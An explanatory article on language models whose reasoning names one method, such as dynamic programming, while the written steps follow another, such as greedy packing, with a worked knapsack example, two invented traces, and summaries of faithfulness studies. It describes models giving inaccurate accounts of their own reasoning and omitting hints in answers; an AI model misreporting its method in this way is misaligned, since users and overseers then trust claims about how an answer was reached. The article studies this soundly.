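# When a Language Model Names One Method and Follows Another: False Claims of Method in Written Reasoning

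## What does it mean to say that a model claimed one method and followed another?

When a large language model solves a problem, it usually describes how it is doing so and often names a method, such as long division, a web search, or a check of every possible combination. Sometimes it names one method and follows another. The standard example comes from optimization, which means finding the best solution, such as the shortest route or the most valuable load. A model writes that it is using dynamic programming, a procedure that guarantees the best solution, but then picks items greedily, taking whatever looks best at each step, which does not guarantee the best solution.

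A *false method claim* is a statement that a model used one method when its written steps, its tool log, or its internal computation show that it used another. "Claim" here refers only to the written text. People rely on such claims. For example, a dispatcher who reads that a delivery plan was made with dynamic programming has good reason to stop looking for a cheaper plan.

### How a model writes its way to an answer

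A language model produces text with a neural network, which consists of layers of small calculating units whose connections have adjustable strengths, or weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers first "pre-train" such a network on billions or trillions of examples, while a learning algorithm adjusts the weights in response to mistakes. When the examples are text, the network receives a passage and has to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

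A language model writes an answer one token at a time. The network takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A 500-token answer takes about 500 runs. No run can change an earlier token, so a model that has made a mistake can only add text after it.

In each round, an enormous number of values change inside the network, but only one token is written. That token becomes input for every later round, so the network can use a subtotal once it is on the page. This is a large part of why it helps to have a model write a *reasoning trace*, the text it produces on the way to an answer, also called its chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground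 and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately wrote "sugar cube". A model that wrote a trace first considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, then settled on the coffee bean.

Developers now train models specifically to write long traces. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its training procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For a first version, R1-Zero, the researchers gave a pre-trained model a template that placed the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. They had the model attempt each question 16 times and scored every attempt by fixed rules.

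reward = accuracy (is the final answer right?) + format (is the reasoning inside its tags?)

The training algorithm compared each attempt with the other 15 by computing an "advantage": it subtracted the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. It then made the tokens of above-average attempts more probable and those of below-average attempts less probable. During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

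That reward does not depend on what the trace contains. The DeepSeek team left the trace unconstrained because they hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might hold the model back. A trace that names dynamic programming but follows a greedy method therefore gets the same reward as one that uses dynamic programming, provided both reach the right number. R1-Zero's traces were also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so for the full R1 model the team added thousands of example traces in a conversational style and a further reward for the share of words in the target language. This further reward, which measures only readability, slightly lowered performance, but the team kept it because people prefer readable text. It is hard to know how closely other companies' training resembles this, since few of them publish as much.

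### The trace, the summary and the explanation afterwards

When someone reports that a model "said" it used some method, it matters which text the statement came from. The raw trace is all the text the model wrote before its answer, and most users of the leading commercial models never see it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for the company's Claude models, states that the visible text is a summary written by a different model and that no setting returns the raw version. On the newest models, even the summary is hidden unless a developer requests it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, in which the company keeps the raw tokens (a few hundred to tens of thousands per response) and offers an optional summary.

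In one of Anthropic's examples, a model finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary of its reasoning names the Euclidean algorithm and gives three lines of division, and the answer names the algorithm again. The divisions do follow that algorithm. But a reader of the summary does not see the raw trace, and if a summary named a method that the trace did not follow, the summarizing model could have introduced the error. Anthropic describes its summaries as preserving the key ideas, which does not guarantee that they preserve the steps.

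A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of an answer given after the answer is fixed. The model gave one for the sugar cube when, having written its answer, it went through the riddle line by line and made each line fit, explaining that a white cube looks dark once it is in coffee. A model also gives a post-hoc explanation when a user asks, a turn later, "How did you work that out?" In OpenAI's illustration of a multi-turn conversation, questions and answers carry over from one turn to the next, but the reasoning tokens do not. A model in that position explains its reasoning without being able to see it. In Anthropic's system, each block of reasoning carries an encrypted copy of the original, which the developer sends back and the server can restore. Whether a later explanation can draw on the original reasoning therefore depends on the product and how it is set up.

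A model's reasoning trace and its answer text can differ in what they report about how the model reached its answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints toward a particular option to 498 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 12 open-weight reasoning models. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the answer texts. Keyword counts are imprecise, and when Young compared three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The gap between trace and answer is more than four times that large, so the counting method probably doesn't explain it. Young takes the gap as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgment, but a keyword count can't establish that, because an answer text is usually much shorter than a trace and leaves out a great deal for no special reason.

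### Three things that can disagree

The *claimed method* is the procedure that the model is using or has used, according to its own text. The *written method* is the procedure that the written steps follow, whatever it is called. The *internal computation* is how the network produces each token through its activations, the values passed between its units.

For example, a model adding up a grocery bill writes that it will use the exact prices, but then it rounds each price to the nearest dollar and adds the rounded numbers. The claimed method differs from the one in the written steps, and anyone who reads the steps can see the difference.

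Suppose a user asks for 12 times 15 and mentions that a friend got 180. The model writes out a correct multiplication ending in 180, but it took that number from the user's remark and would have written steps leading to it regardless. The written method differs from the internal computation, and a reader can't tell this from the text. If the model also writes "I multiplied it out", that statement correctly describes the written steps but is false as an account of how the model got the answer.

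A model may also claim a method without writing out any steps. For example, a user asks what day of the week July 4, 1776 fell on, and the model replies that it was a Thursday and that it counted back using a calendar formula. The model may have used the formula, or it may have reproduced a pairing of date and weekday that appears often in its training text. In the second case, the claimed method differs from the internal computation.

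When a model can run programs or search the web, we can also compare its claims about its method with the log of what it ran. The statement "I searched for this" is false if the log contains no search.

It is harder to identify the method a model followed internally than the one it followed on the page. Written steps are definite enough to name, but a network's computation may not match any method that a textbook names, and it may mix several methods at once. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, point out that a truly faithful account would require interpreting things like the network's every activation, which no reader could follow, so they test how the text behaves instead. Saying that a model "followed another method" is therefore a firm claim about written steps or a tool log, but usually a more tentative one about the internal computation.

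### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers had terms for this problem before reasoning models existed. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that research on software that explains the decisions of language-processing programs kept conflating two qualities of an explanation. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the decision.

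An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system with a separate component that writes explanations, trained on explanations written by people. It will produce explanations that people find sensible, but nothing ties them to how the system reached its decision. An explanation like "The user seemed to want option B, so B" might be perfectly faithful, but it would persuade nobody. Similarly, one of R1-Zero's half-English, half-Chinese traces might record exactly the intermediate results that the network went on to use, and most readers would still give up on it.

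Jacovi and Goldberg worried most about explanations that are plausible but not faithful. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the accompanying explanation, and takes it for the program's real reasons. A clumsy explanation would at least make the judge suspicious.

They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do that would not need the explanation. Asking readers to rate explanations measures plausibility. They invent a system to show that even useful explanations can mislead in this way. It highlights random meaningful words whenever a program is right and random punctuation whenever the program is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlighted words over the punctuation and make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing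 about how the program decides.

The argument holds for method claims about the model's internal computation, but not for the one about the grocery bill. There, the claim and the steps that contradict it are both on the page, so a careful reader can see the contradiction without access to the network.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation is faithful without exception, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes and so loses information. They call for judging faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, and later researchers have proposed formal definitions and tests. It makes sense to judge claims of method by degree and by task too, because a model could name its methods accurately in arithmetic and badly in scheduling, and a single overall rating would not show the difference.

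### Greedy algorithms and dynamic programming

A *greedy algorithm* builds a solution one choice at a time, taking whatever looks best at that moment and never revising a choice. For example, a cashier can make change by always handing over the largest coin that doesn't exceed the amount still owed. This rule gives the fewest coins possible with American coins, but the same rule sometimes uses more stamps than necessary with American postage denominations, as a counterexample in the University of Washington's *Greedy Algorithms* shows.

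*Dynamic programming* solves each subproblem it needs once, stores the results, and combines them into a solution guaranteed to be optimal. Erickson (2018), in the textbook chapter *Dynamic Programming*, calls it "recursion without repetition", where recursion means defining the answer to a problem in terms of the answers to smaller versions of it. Chekuri and Hulett (2025), in *Greedy Algorithms*, explain that dynamic programming considers all the options and takes the best, while a greedy algorithm just makes a decision.

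People tend to associate dynamic programming with tables because it stores its results. Erickson warns students against this because the hard part is finding a correct rule that connects each subproblem to the smaller ones, and the table is useless if the rule is wrong. The same warning applies to reasoning traces, where a model can label a grid "DP table" but fill it in greedily. A reader can tell by checking how each entry follows from the earlier ones.

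Greedy methods sometimes find the best solution. Chekuri and Hulett prove that repeatedly picking the job that finishes earliest fits as many jobs as possible onto one machine. That rule can fail when the jobs have different rewards and the aim is to collect the largest total. Erickson thinks problems with a correct greedy solution are very rare, but says greed is many students' first intuition on problems that call for dynamic programming.

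### Right answers and motives

Greedy choices often happen to reach the optimum, even on problems where nothing guarantees it. A false method claim can therefore accompany a correct answer, and checking that answer will not reveal it. Han and colleagues found something similar for faithfulness in general. They ran 12 downloadable reasoning models on 7,186 problems and judged 49.7% of the outputs unfaithful. After they allowed for differences between models and between tasks, the link between accuracy and faithfulness was weak and not statistically significant. They tested whether the reasoning and answer were consistent, and whether inserting a contrary argument changed either one. They did not examine the names of methods, so their result supports the point about method claims only by analogy. A wrong answer doesn't prove that a method claim is false either, since a model can carry out the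 method it named and make an arithmetic mistake.

The term "false method claim" also implies nothing about intent. It requires only that a statement disagree with the record, whereas a lie requires someone who knows the truth and means to mislead. The disagreement alone can't show why a model produced the statement. Similarly, a factory-made jar of jam labeled "handmade" is mislabeled whether someone meant to deceive customers or loaded the wrong roll of labels by mistake.

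## How does a false method claim differ from an arithmetic error?

An *execution error* is a slip, such as a wrong sum, that a model makes while carrying out the method it claimed. In a false method claim, the model names one method but follows another, so the claim can be false even if every sum in the reasoning trace is right. Both can lead to a wrong final number, and a reader who sees only that number often can't tell which one caused it.

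### One knapsack problem, worked in full

In the knapsack problem, a person has a bag with a weight limit and wants to pack the most valuable load it can hold. There is one of each item, and it has to go in whole or stay out. Suppose the bag holds 10 units of weight and there are three items:

| Item | Weight | Value | Value per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 30 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 24 | 4.8 |
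| C | 5 | 24 | 4.8 |

A natural greedy rule is to take the items in order of value per unit of weight and skip any that no longer fit. This rule packs A, which leaves 4 units of space. Neither B nor C fits, so the load is worth 30. The best load is B and C together, which fill the bag exactly and are worth 48.

Dynamic programming finds that load by solving smaller versions of the problem. Number the items 1, 2 and 3, and let f(i, c) be the greatest value that the first i items can give in a bag of capacity c. With no items, the value is 0. For each further item, with value v_i and weight w_i, there are two options. Leaving it out gives f(i−1, c). Packing it gives v_i plus the best use of the space that remains. Therefore:

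f(i, c) = max( f(i−1, c), v_i + f(i−1, c−w_i) ) if item i fits, meaning w_i ≤ c

f(i, c) = f(i−1, c) if it does not fit

A rule of this kind, which defines each value through smaller ones, is a recurrence. Wayne (2005), in *Dynamic Programming I*, a set of lecture slides, gives the same recurrence with the same condition. A full table for the three items would have 33 cells, one for each item and each capacity from 0 to 10, but the answer f(3, 10) depends on only five of the others:

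| Items available | Capacity 0 | Capacity 5 | Capacity 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| A and B | not needed | 24 | 30 |
| A, B and C | not needed | not needed | 48 |

A alone is worth 30 at capacity 10 and nothing at capacity 5, where it doesn't fit. With B available, packing it at capacity 5 gives 24, so f(2, 5) = 24. At capacity 10, leaving B out keeps the 30 from A, while packing B gives 24 + f(1, 5) = 24, so f(2, 10) = 30. For the last cell, the choice is between leaving C out, worth f(2, 10) = 30, and packing it, worth 24 + f(2, 5) = 48.

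Wayne also explains how to recover the load from the table. An item belongs in the load if its row has a higher value than the row above. The value rises from 30 to 48 when C becomes available, so C goes in. That leaves 5 units of capacity, and at that capacity the value rises from 0 to 24 when B becomes available, so B goes in too, leaving no room for A.

The answer depends on the cell f(2, 5) = 24, because packing C beats the 30 from A only if f(2, 5) is more than 6. The greedy method never computes this cell. It packs A first, which leaves 4 units of space for the rest of the run. It would have 5 units left only if it had packed C and not A. Its answer is the one the recurrence would return if f(2, 5) were zero.

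### Two invented traces

The two traces below are invented, so they show what the errors look like but not how often models make them. In the "greedy trace", the model claims dynamic programming and returns 30:

> I'll use dynamic programming to guarantee the best value. Value per unit of weight: A = 30/6 = 5, B = 24/5 = 4.8, C = 24/5 = 4.8. Step 1: include A. The value is 30 and the remaining capacity is 10 − 6 = 4. Step 2: B weighs 5, which is more than 4, so the value stays at 30. Step 3: C weighs 5, which is more than 4, so the value stays at 30. The dynamic programming solution is 30.

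In the "table trace", the model makes the same claim and fills in the cells, but adds badly:

> I'll use dynamic programming. Let f(i, c) be the best value from the first i items with capacity c. f(1, 0) = 0, f(1, 5) = 0 and f(1, 10) = 30. f(2, 5) = max(0, 24 + 0) = 24. f(2, 10) = max(30, 24 + 0) = 30. f(3, 10) = max(30, 24 + 24) = max(30, 46) = 46. The best value is 46.

The only mistake in the table trace is that it adds 24 and 24 to get 46 instead of 48. Correcting that sum makes the whole trace right. Even uncorrected, the trace leads to the best load, because 46 is still more than 30 and the table still points to C and then B, but it undervalues that load by 2.

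The greedy trace has no such line to correct, because its arithmetic is right. 30/6 is 5, 10 − 6 is 4, and 5 is more than 4. Changing the final 30 to 48 would only make the last line contradict the others. To reach 48, the model would have to go back to before it packed A and work out what it could get without A, which it never did. Replacing "dynamic programming" with "a greedy rule" and deleting the guarantee would make the description of the method accurate, but the load would still be worth 18 less than the best one.

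An answer of 30 does not prove that a model was greedy. Suppose the model in the table trace had written f(2, 5) = 4 instead of 24. Packing C would then seem to be worth 28 and leaving it out would be worth 30, so the table would return 30, as the greedy rule does. This would still be an execution error. The repair takes slightly longer because the model has to correct f(2, 5) and then recompute f(3, 10), but the method does not change.

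### When the answer gives nothing away

If the bag holds 11 units instead, the greedy rule packs A, which leaves 5 units, then packs B and reaches 54. The table gives the same value: f(2, 11) = max(30, 24 + 30) = 54, and adding C doesn't improve on it. A model that followed the greedy steps would report the true optimum, but its claim to have used dynamic programming would still be false.

10 is the only whole-number capacity at which the methods disagree for these three items. Below 10, the bag can hold at most one item, and the greedy rule picks the best one that fits. From 11 to 15, the best load is A with one of the others, and from 16 everything fits.

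Wayne's slides contain a larger example that behaves in much the same way. Students get five items and three greedy rules: most valuable first, lightest first, and highest value per unit of weight first. At a capacity of 11 kg, the best load is worth $40, and none of the rules finds it. The ratio rule reaches only $35 there, yet it matches the optimum in Wayne's table at every whole-number capacity from 0 to 10. A *separating instance* is an input on which two methods give different answers, and anyone who wants to test a method claim by looking at answers needs one.

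### When the two methods always agree

Some problems have no separating instance, because a suitable greedy rule always finds an optimum. *From Dynamic Programs to Greedy Algorithms* (van Melkebeek, 2026), a paper on teaching algorithms, derives several such rules by simplifying the dynamic program's recurrence. One applies to knapsack problems where all items have the same value, so the aim is to pack as many as possible. Packing the lightest item first leaves at least as much space as packing any other, and extra space can never lower the value of the best load, so there is no need to work out the alternatives. If A were worth 24, like B and C, the ratio rule would pack the lighter B and C first and reach the optimum of 48.

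Van Melkebeek notes that a greedy rule also works when a person can pack part of an item. In the original example, the ratio rule would then pack all of A and four-fifths of B, for a value of 30 + 19.2 = 49.2, and no other combination has a higher value.

Van Melkebeek also discusses a general condition from earlier work. Suppose two partial solutions differ only in their latest step, and the greedy rule ranks one above the other. For every complete solution that builds on the lower-ranked one, there must be one at least as good that builds on the higher-ranked one. The example with capacity 10 breaks this condition. The ratio rule ranks A above B as the first choice, but a load that starts with B can reach 48, while one that starts with A can't exceed 30.

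Where the condition holds, a greedy trace labeled "dynamic programming" still misdescribes its steps, but the answer is no worse for it. The label can also be debatable. Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest routes, is usually taught as greedy, but van Melkebeek points out that it resembles a dynamic program in some respects. Calling a model's claim false for using either name there would be harsh. The greedy knapsack trace is more clearly mislabeled, because it contains no solved subproblems to combine.

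### Errors across many inputs

A single trace can show where an error lies and how to fix it, and several can show whether the error follows a pattern. Anyone can run the ratio rule on new items and predict what a model using it will answer, including when it will be wrong. For example, if the weights and the capacity all double, the rule still gives 30, and the best answer is still 48. But seeing a model write 24 + 24 = 46 once gives little idea of where it will slip next.

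Arithmetic errors can be regular too. A model might drop the carry whenever the digits in a column add up to 10 or more, which would make its mistakes predictable. Regularity alone is therefore weak evidence of a false method claim. The evidence is much stronger when the model's wrong answers match the ones a specific other method gives where it fails, and the steps leading to them belong to that method.

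Missing values are useful evidence for the same reason, but a checker has to look for the right ones. The name f(2, 5) depends on the order of the items. If A came last instead of first, the deciding cell would be f(1, 5), but it would still record that 5 units of space can hold items worth 24. A model can also leave out most of the table and still be using dynamic programming. As Erickson says, an explicit table isn't necessary if the algorithm stores the results of a correct recurrence. The greedy trace doesn't include the comparison that decides the answer in any form. This absence establishes which method the trace follows, though the network could have computed something it did not write down.

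### Two cases that are neither

A model can return a poor load without making a false method claim or an arithmetic mistake. It can also truthfully say that it used dynamic programming even if it applied the method to the wrong problem.

| What the model does | Is the method claim true? | Where the fault lies | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls greedy steps dynamic programming | No | In the match between name and steps | A new method, or an honest name |
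| Fills in the right table but adds badly | Yes | In one calculation | Correcting it and any cells that depend on it |
| Uses a greedy rule and says so | Yes | In the choice of method, if the user needs the optimum | A new method |
| Fills in a table from a wrong recurrence | Yes, but for another problem | In the formulation | A correct recurrence and a new table |

Suppose a model writes "I'll take items by value per unit of weight, which may not give the best load" and answers 30. This warning lets the user decide whether 30 is good enough. If the model then adds that 30 is the optimum, it makes a false claim about the result, but its description of the method is still accurate. Erickson proposes a rule for algorithms courses that addresses a similar gap between an answer and its justification: students get no credit for a greedy algorithm without a formal proof, even when the algorithm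 is correct. Students need the proof to show that a right answer wasn't luck.

A model that gets the recurrence wrong might write f(i, c−w_i) where the formula should have f(i−1, c−w_i), which lets it pack the same item more than once. The faulty table still returns the correct values at capacities 10 and 11, 48 and 54. At capacity 12 it returns 60 by packing A twice, although there is only one A and the best allowed load is worth 54. Every sum in the table follows from the recurrence, and the method is dynamic programming, but it solves a problem with an unlimited supply of each item.

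Erickson asks students to state in plain English what problem a recurrence solves before they give the formula, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the solution is correct. The same habit would help with a reasoning trace. If the model has written that each item can be used only once, a reader can see when the formula breaks that rule. Recurrence notation can also hide a greedy rule. A model might write g(i) = g(i−1) + v_i whenever item i fits in the space left, and call g a dynamic programming table. That formula never considers leaving out an item that fits, so the claim to use dynamic programming is false.

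### How researchers classified errors in 2023

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study of mistakes in written reasoning, sorted them in a similar way but didn't look for false method claims. It tested language models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a dynamic programming problem. In the last of these, the model gets a list of whole numbers, each from −5 to 5, and must choose the numbers with the largest sum without choosing any two that are next to each other. In the list 4, 5, 4, for instance, a greedy solver takes the 5 and can then take nothing else, while the best selection is the two 4s.

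The researchers' recurrence resembles the one for the knapsack. Working from the end of the list, it compares skipping each number with taking it and skipping the next. They taught the models with "scratchpads", which write out every step of a run of the algorithm. Their sample scratchpad solves the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2 by choosing 3 and 5, for a total of 8. Taking the largest available number each time selects the same numbers, so even this example doesn't distinguish the two methods.

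For the error analysis, Dziri and colleagues compared each value that a model wrote with the value in a correct run. They did this for GPT-4, which saw a few worked examples in its prompt, and for a version of GPT-3 that they had trained further on scratchpads. A value counted as fully correct if it and everything leading to it were right. Otherwise it fell into one of three groups:

- A *local error* is a wrong calculation from correct inputs. Writing 24 + 24 = 46 is one.
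- A *propagation error* is a correct calculation from inputs of which at least one is wrong. If a model writes f(2, 5) = 4 and then correctly concludes that f(3, 10) = 30, the 30 is a propagation error.
- A *restoration error* is a correct value that doesn't follow from the calculation that should have produced it. If a model writes f(2, 5) = 4 but then gives f(3, 10) = 48, the 48 is a restoration error.

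Almost all values in the early steps were fully correct, but that share fell sharply toward zero in later steps. Propagation errors were usually more common than local ones, so many wrong values came from correct calculations on values that were already wrong. Dziri and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why long calculations go wrong. In the simplest case, where each step fails with probability ε and no mistake is undone, a model gets n steps right with probability (1−ε)^n. At one error per hundred steps, a 33-cell table comes out entirely right about 72% of the time. A table for 20 items and capacities from 0 to 100 has 2,020 cells and would almost never be entirely right. Execution errors therefore become more likely as the table grows, unless the model makes fewer of them per step or catches them, whereas a greedy method can miss the optimum in three steps without any execution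 error.

Restoration errors are the closest to false method claims, because the written steps do not account for the value that follows them. Dziri and colleagues found a high proportion of these errors in the dynamic programming task and took this as a sign of memorization. They also report that 82.3% of correct final answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplication problems came with at least one error in the working. Problems of this size were absent from training, which suggests that the figure is for the fine-tuned GPT-3.

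Memorization is one possible explanation for the dynamic programming result. Another is that many steps in that task have only two possible results, such as whether to choose a number, so a faulty calculation can easily give the right one. A model could also guess well from nearby numbers. The researchers calculated that, in lists of five to ten numbers, knowing the first three removes about 97% of the uncertainty about whether the first number belongs in the answer. They had no access to the models' activations and could not establish which explanation was right.

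Their classification also has no suitable category for a model that follows another method. It counts any value that doesn't appear in the correct run as wrong. In the greedy knapsack trace, 30/6 = 5 is a correct calculation from correct inputs, but the dynamic programming table contains no such ratio. The value would count as wrong without meeting the definition of any of the three errors, and correct steps based on it would look like propagation errors with no original mistake. This mattered less in the study because the scratchpads told the models which algorithm to follow.

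A later experiment suggests that some of the mistakes came from how the scratchpads were written. Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Empirical Complexity of Reasoning and Planning in LLMs*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same dynamic programming task. The original worked examples compared two quantities in a single line, so a model had to look up several earlier values and add two of them while writing the comparison. Rewritten examples stated each value and the sum first, and accuracy improved by more than 20% in many cases. With the original examples, the models were only about as accurate as when they answered directly.

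These models are all several generations old, and their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. The improvement still illustrates a difference between the two kinds of error. Writing out more intermediate values can prevent slips in a method the model is already following. In the greedy knapsack trace, it would only give more detail about how the model packed A.

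## Do models follow greedy shortcuts on problems that call for exact methods?

When language models solve optimization problems without running code, they often give a valid but suboptimal solution of the kind a greedy method produces. The evidence is strongest for models without special training in long reasoning. Reasoning models vary more. One tends to start from a greedy guess and improve it, while another tries candidate after candidate until it runs out of space. The researchers who gathered this evidence examined answers, choices and activations, but did not count how often a model claimed to use dynamic programming while following a greedy rule.

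### A test made of one rule's failures

In *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025) gave models the knapsack problem, graph coloring and the traveling salesperson problem. Graph coloring means coloring the points of a network with as few colors as possible so that no two linked points match. The traveling salesperson problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. All three problems are NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large instance quickly. Dynamic programming is still practical for a knapsack whose capacity is a modest whole number.

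Their random set has 150 instances of each problem, and the knapsacks have from 4 to 24 items. The researchers also ran a simple greedy rule on every instance. For the knapsack, they used the ratio rule from the earlier example, which found the best load for 75.3% of the random instances. On those instances, we can't tell from a correct answer whether a model packed greedily or used an exact method.

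For the hard set, the researchers kept only instances where their greedy rule misses the optimum. The ratio rule therefore scores zero on this set, and every knapsack in it is a separating instance for that rule.

The models had to solve each problem in writing. Those without built-in reasoning, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, also got the instruction "Let's think step by step". In a separate condition, the models wrote a short program that described the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimization package, which then solved it. The table shows the share of textbook-style knapsack problems for which each approach found the best load.

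| Approach | Random set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio rule | 75.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, in writing | 48.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, in writing | 37.3% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, in writing | 62.7% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o, code for Gurobi | 89.3% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, code for Gurobi | 98.0% | 97.3% |

Duchnowski and colleagues infer from the drop on the hard set that the standard models, when working in writing, "primarily follow a greedy strategy". They do not draw this conclusion about R1.

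### What GPT-4o was probably doing

There is good evidence that GPT-4o did not use dynamic programming. The size of a dynamic programming table depends on the number of items and the capacity, not on whether the ratio rule works. If GPT-4o had been filling in tables, it should have scored about the same on both sets, provided the instances were of similar size. It did score about the same when Gurobi solved the problem, so it could evidently read and describe the hard instances. Without Gurobi, its score fell by 30 percentage points on the hard instances.

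GPT-4o's wrong answers also look greedy. Like a greedy packer, it usually erred by choosing a valid load worth less than the maximum. Such loads made up 44% of its answers on the random set and 72% on the hard set, while loads that broke the weight limit made up 2% on each set.

The researchers also limited GPT-4o's written answers to 1,024 tokens. For 24 items and a capacity of 50, a full table has 24 × 51 = 1,224 cells, more than the number of tokens available. On the larger instances, a model under that limit would have to take some shortcut, whatever it called its method.

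But GPT-4o's scores don't match those of the ratio rule either. A model that carried out the rule perfectly would get 75.3% on the random set and nothing on the hard set, whereas GPT-4o got 48% and 18%. The rule fails on 24.7% of the random knapsacks. If GPT-4o solved 18% of those, as it did on the hard set, it must have solved about 58% of the others to reach 48% overall. The same rough calculation for R1 gives about 67% where the rule works and 49% where it fails. So GPT-4o's success depended much more than R1's on whether the greedy rule works, though GPT-4o still missed about two in five of the knapsacks that the rule solves. Execution errors could account for many of those misses.

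GPT-4o solved 18% of the hard set, so it sometimes did something other than apply the ratio rule correctly, but it could have been following a different greedy rule. Suppose a bag holds 10 units of weight, and the items are a small one with weight 1 and value 6 and a large one with weight 10 and value 50. The ratio rule packs the small item first, which leaves no room for the large one, so the total value is 6. Taking the most valuable item first gives 50, the optimum. Duchnowski and colleagues ran this second rule on their hard set, and it solved 61.3% of the knapsacks, more than three times as many as GPT-4o.

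The drop could also occur without the model following the greedy rule. A model that tried several promising loads and kept the best would also tend to do worse on the hard set, where the best load often leaves out an item that looks like an obvious choice. Comparing each wrong load with the one the ratio rule produces would help to decide between these explanations. The paper reports whether answers were valid and optimal, but not how often they matched the greedy load.

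Accuracy fell as the problems got larger as well, but this says little about method. Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026), in *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, prove a limit that applies to any reasoner:

probability of finding the optimum ≤ (I + 1) / log₂ N

Here N is the effective number of solutions that could be the optimum, and I is the information, in bits, that the reasoner has gathered about which one is. With 1,024 possibilities, log₂ N is 10, so a reasoner with 4 bits can succeed at most half the time. With about a million possibilities and the same 4 bits, log₂ N is 20 and the limit falls to a quarter. A greedy model and a careful but incomplete searcher would both get worse as problems grew unless they gathered more information.

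Duchnowski and colleagues also tried a prompt that included a worked example, and GPT-4o's score fell from 50.0% to 14.7% between the two sets. The reasoning in the worked example was itself greedy, so GPT-4o may have just copied its method. The scores in the table are better evidence of which method a model uses by default, because those prompts contained no example.

The wording of the problem mattered too. In one version, the model had to pack a bag with as little value as possible while reaching a minimum total weight. The researchers set that minimum so that the right answer is exactly the items left out in the usual version, which makes the two problems equally hard. Yet GPT-4o solved 36.7% of the hard knapsacks in this version, twice as many as in the usual one. The researchers list several possible reasons but don't settle on one. A program that filled in a table would do equally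 well on both versions, so GPT-4o was probably not following one fixed procedure for both.

### R1 ran out of space

R1's results don't fit a greedy strategy well, and graph coloring shows this most clearly. The greedy coloring rule solved 98.0% of the random instances and none of the hard ones, which were built to make it fail. R1 solved 100% of the random instances and 98% of the hard ones. A weaker rule that colors the points in random order solved 45% of the hard instances, so it wouldn't explain R1's score either.

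Duchnowski and colleagues read 100 of R1's unsuccessful written attempts across the three problems. In 93 of them, R1 reached the limit of about 10,000 tokens before it settled on a solution. It tended to generate as many candidates as it could and to check its intermediate conclusions repeatedly, even on simple instances. This is closer to brute-force search than to greedy packing or dynamic programming.

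R1's drop from 62.7% to 48.7% may reflect longer searches on the hard set that ended without an answer, more than greedy choices. The detailed results list all of R1's failures on textbook knapsacks as valid loads with too little value, which is how greedy failures would look. But in the reversed version, where packing nothing breaks the rules, R1's failures appear as invalid answers. The scoring program would produce both patterns if it treated a missing answer as an empty bag.

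R1's success rate also depended on wording. On the same random knapsack problems, it found the best solution 52.0% of the time when the items were offers from customers at a lemonade stand and 80.7% of the time when they were party decorations. A method that uses only the numbers would give the same answer whatever the story, although a model could use such a method and still take longer to start it on some stories than on others.

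### Picking the next job in a factory

Scheduling tasks let researchers observe each choice a model makes, as well as its final answer. Cao and Yuan (2025), in *ReflecSched*, asked models to schedule work in a simulated factory, where each job consists of several operations and each operation can run on certain machines. New jobs arrive and machines break down during the simulation. The aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. At every decision point, the model received a description of the factory and chose one of the available actions.

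The researchers defined the greedy action as the one that finishes soonest:

finish time = earliest possible start + processing time

The Greedy Decision Ratio, the share of decisions in which the model picked the greedy action, was about 80–90% across the models tested. The benchmark was balanced so that no single simple rule would do best on it, which makes it less likely that the models had just recognized a good rule.

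One of their examples shows how such a choice can lengthen a schedule. An operation can wait for a busy machine or start at once on a free one, where it will finish 0.05 time units sooner. The greedy scheduler takes the free machine, which another job then needs for its last operation. Its schedule takes 7.51 time units, while one that keeps the machine free takes 6.51.

A good schedule can also include many actions that finish soonest, especially when there are few to choose from, so a ratio of 80–90% does not mean that the models ran a greedy algorithm 80–90% of the time. The ratio is more informative with a comparison, such as the same ratio for the best known schedule. It also measures only actions, so two models that act alike get the same ratio even if one writes "I am planning ahead" and the other writes "I'll take whatever finishes first."

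Two other experiments by Cao and Yuan bear more directly on method. In one, they removed the list of job structures and machine processing times, which made up over 70% of the prompt's text. Models ranging from 0.6 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable weights in the network) produced schedules that were about as good without it. Planning ahead requires knowing which operations come next and how long they take, so models that did about as well without this information were probably not planning far ahead when they had it.

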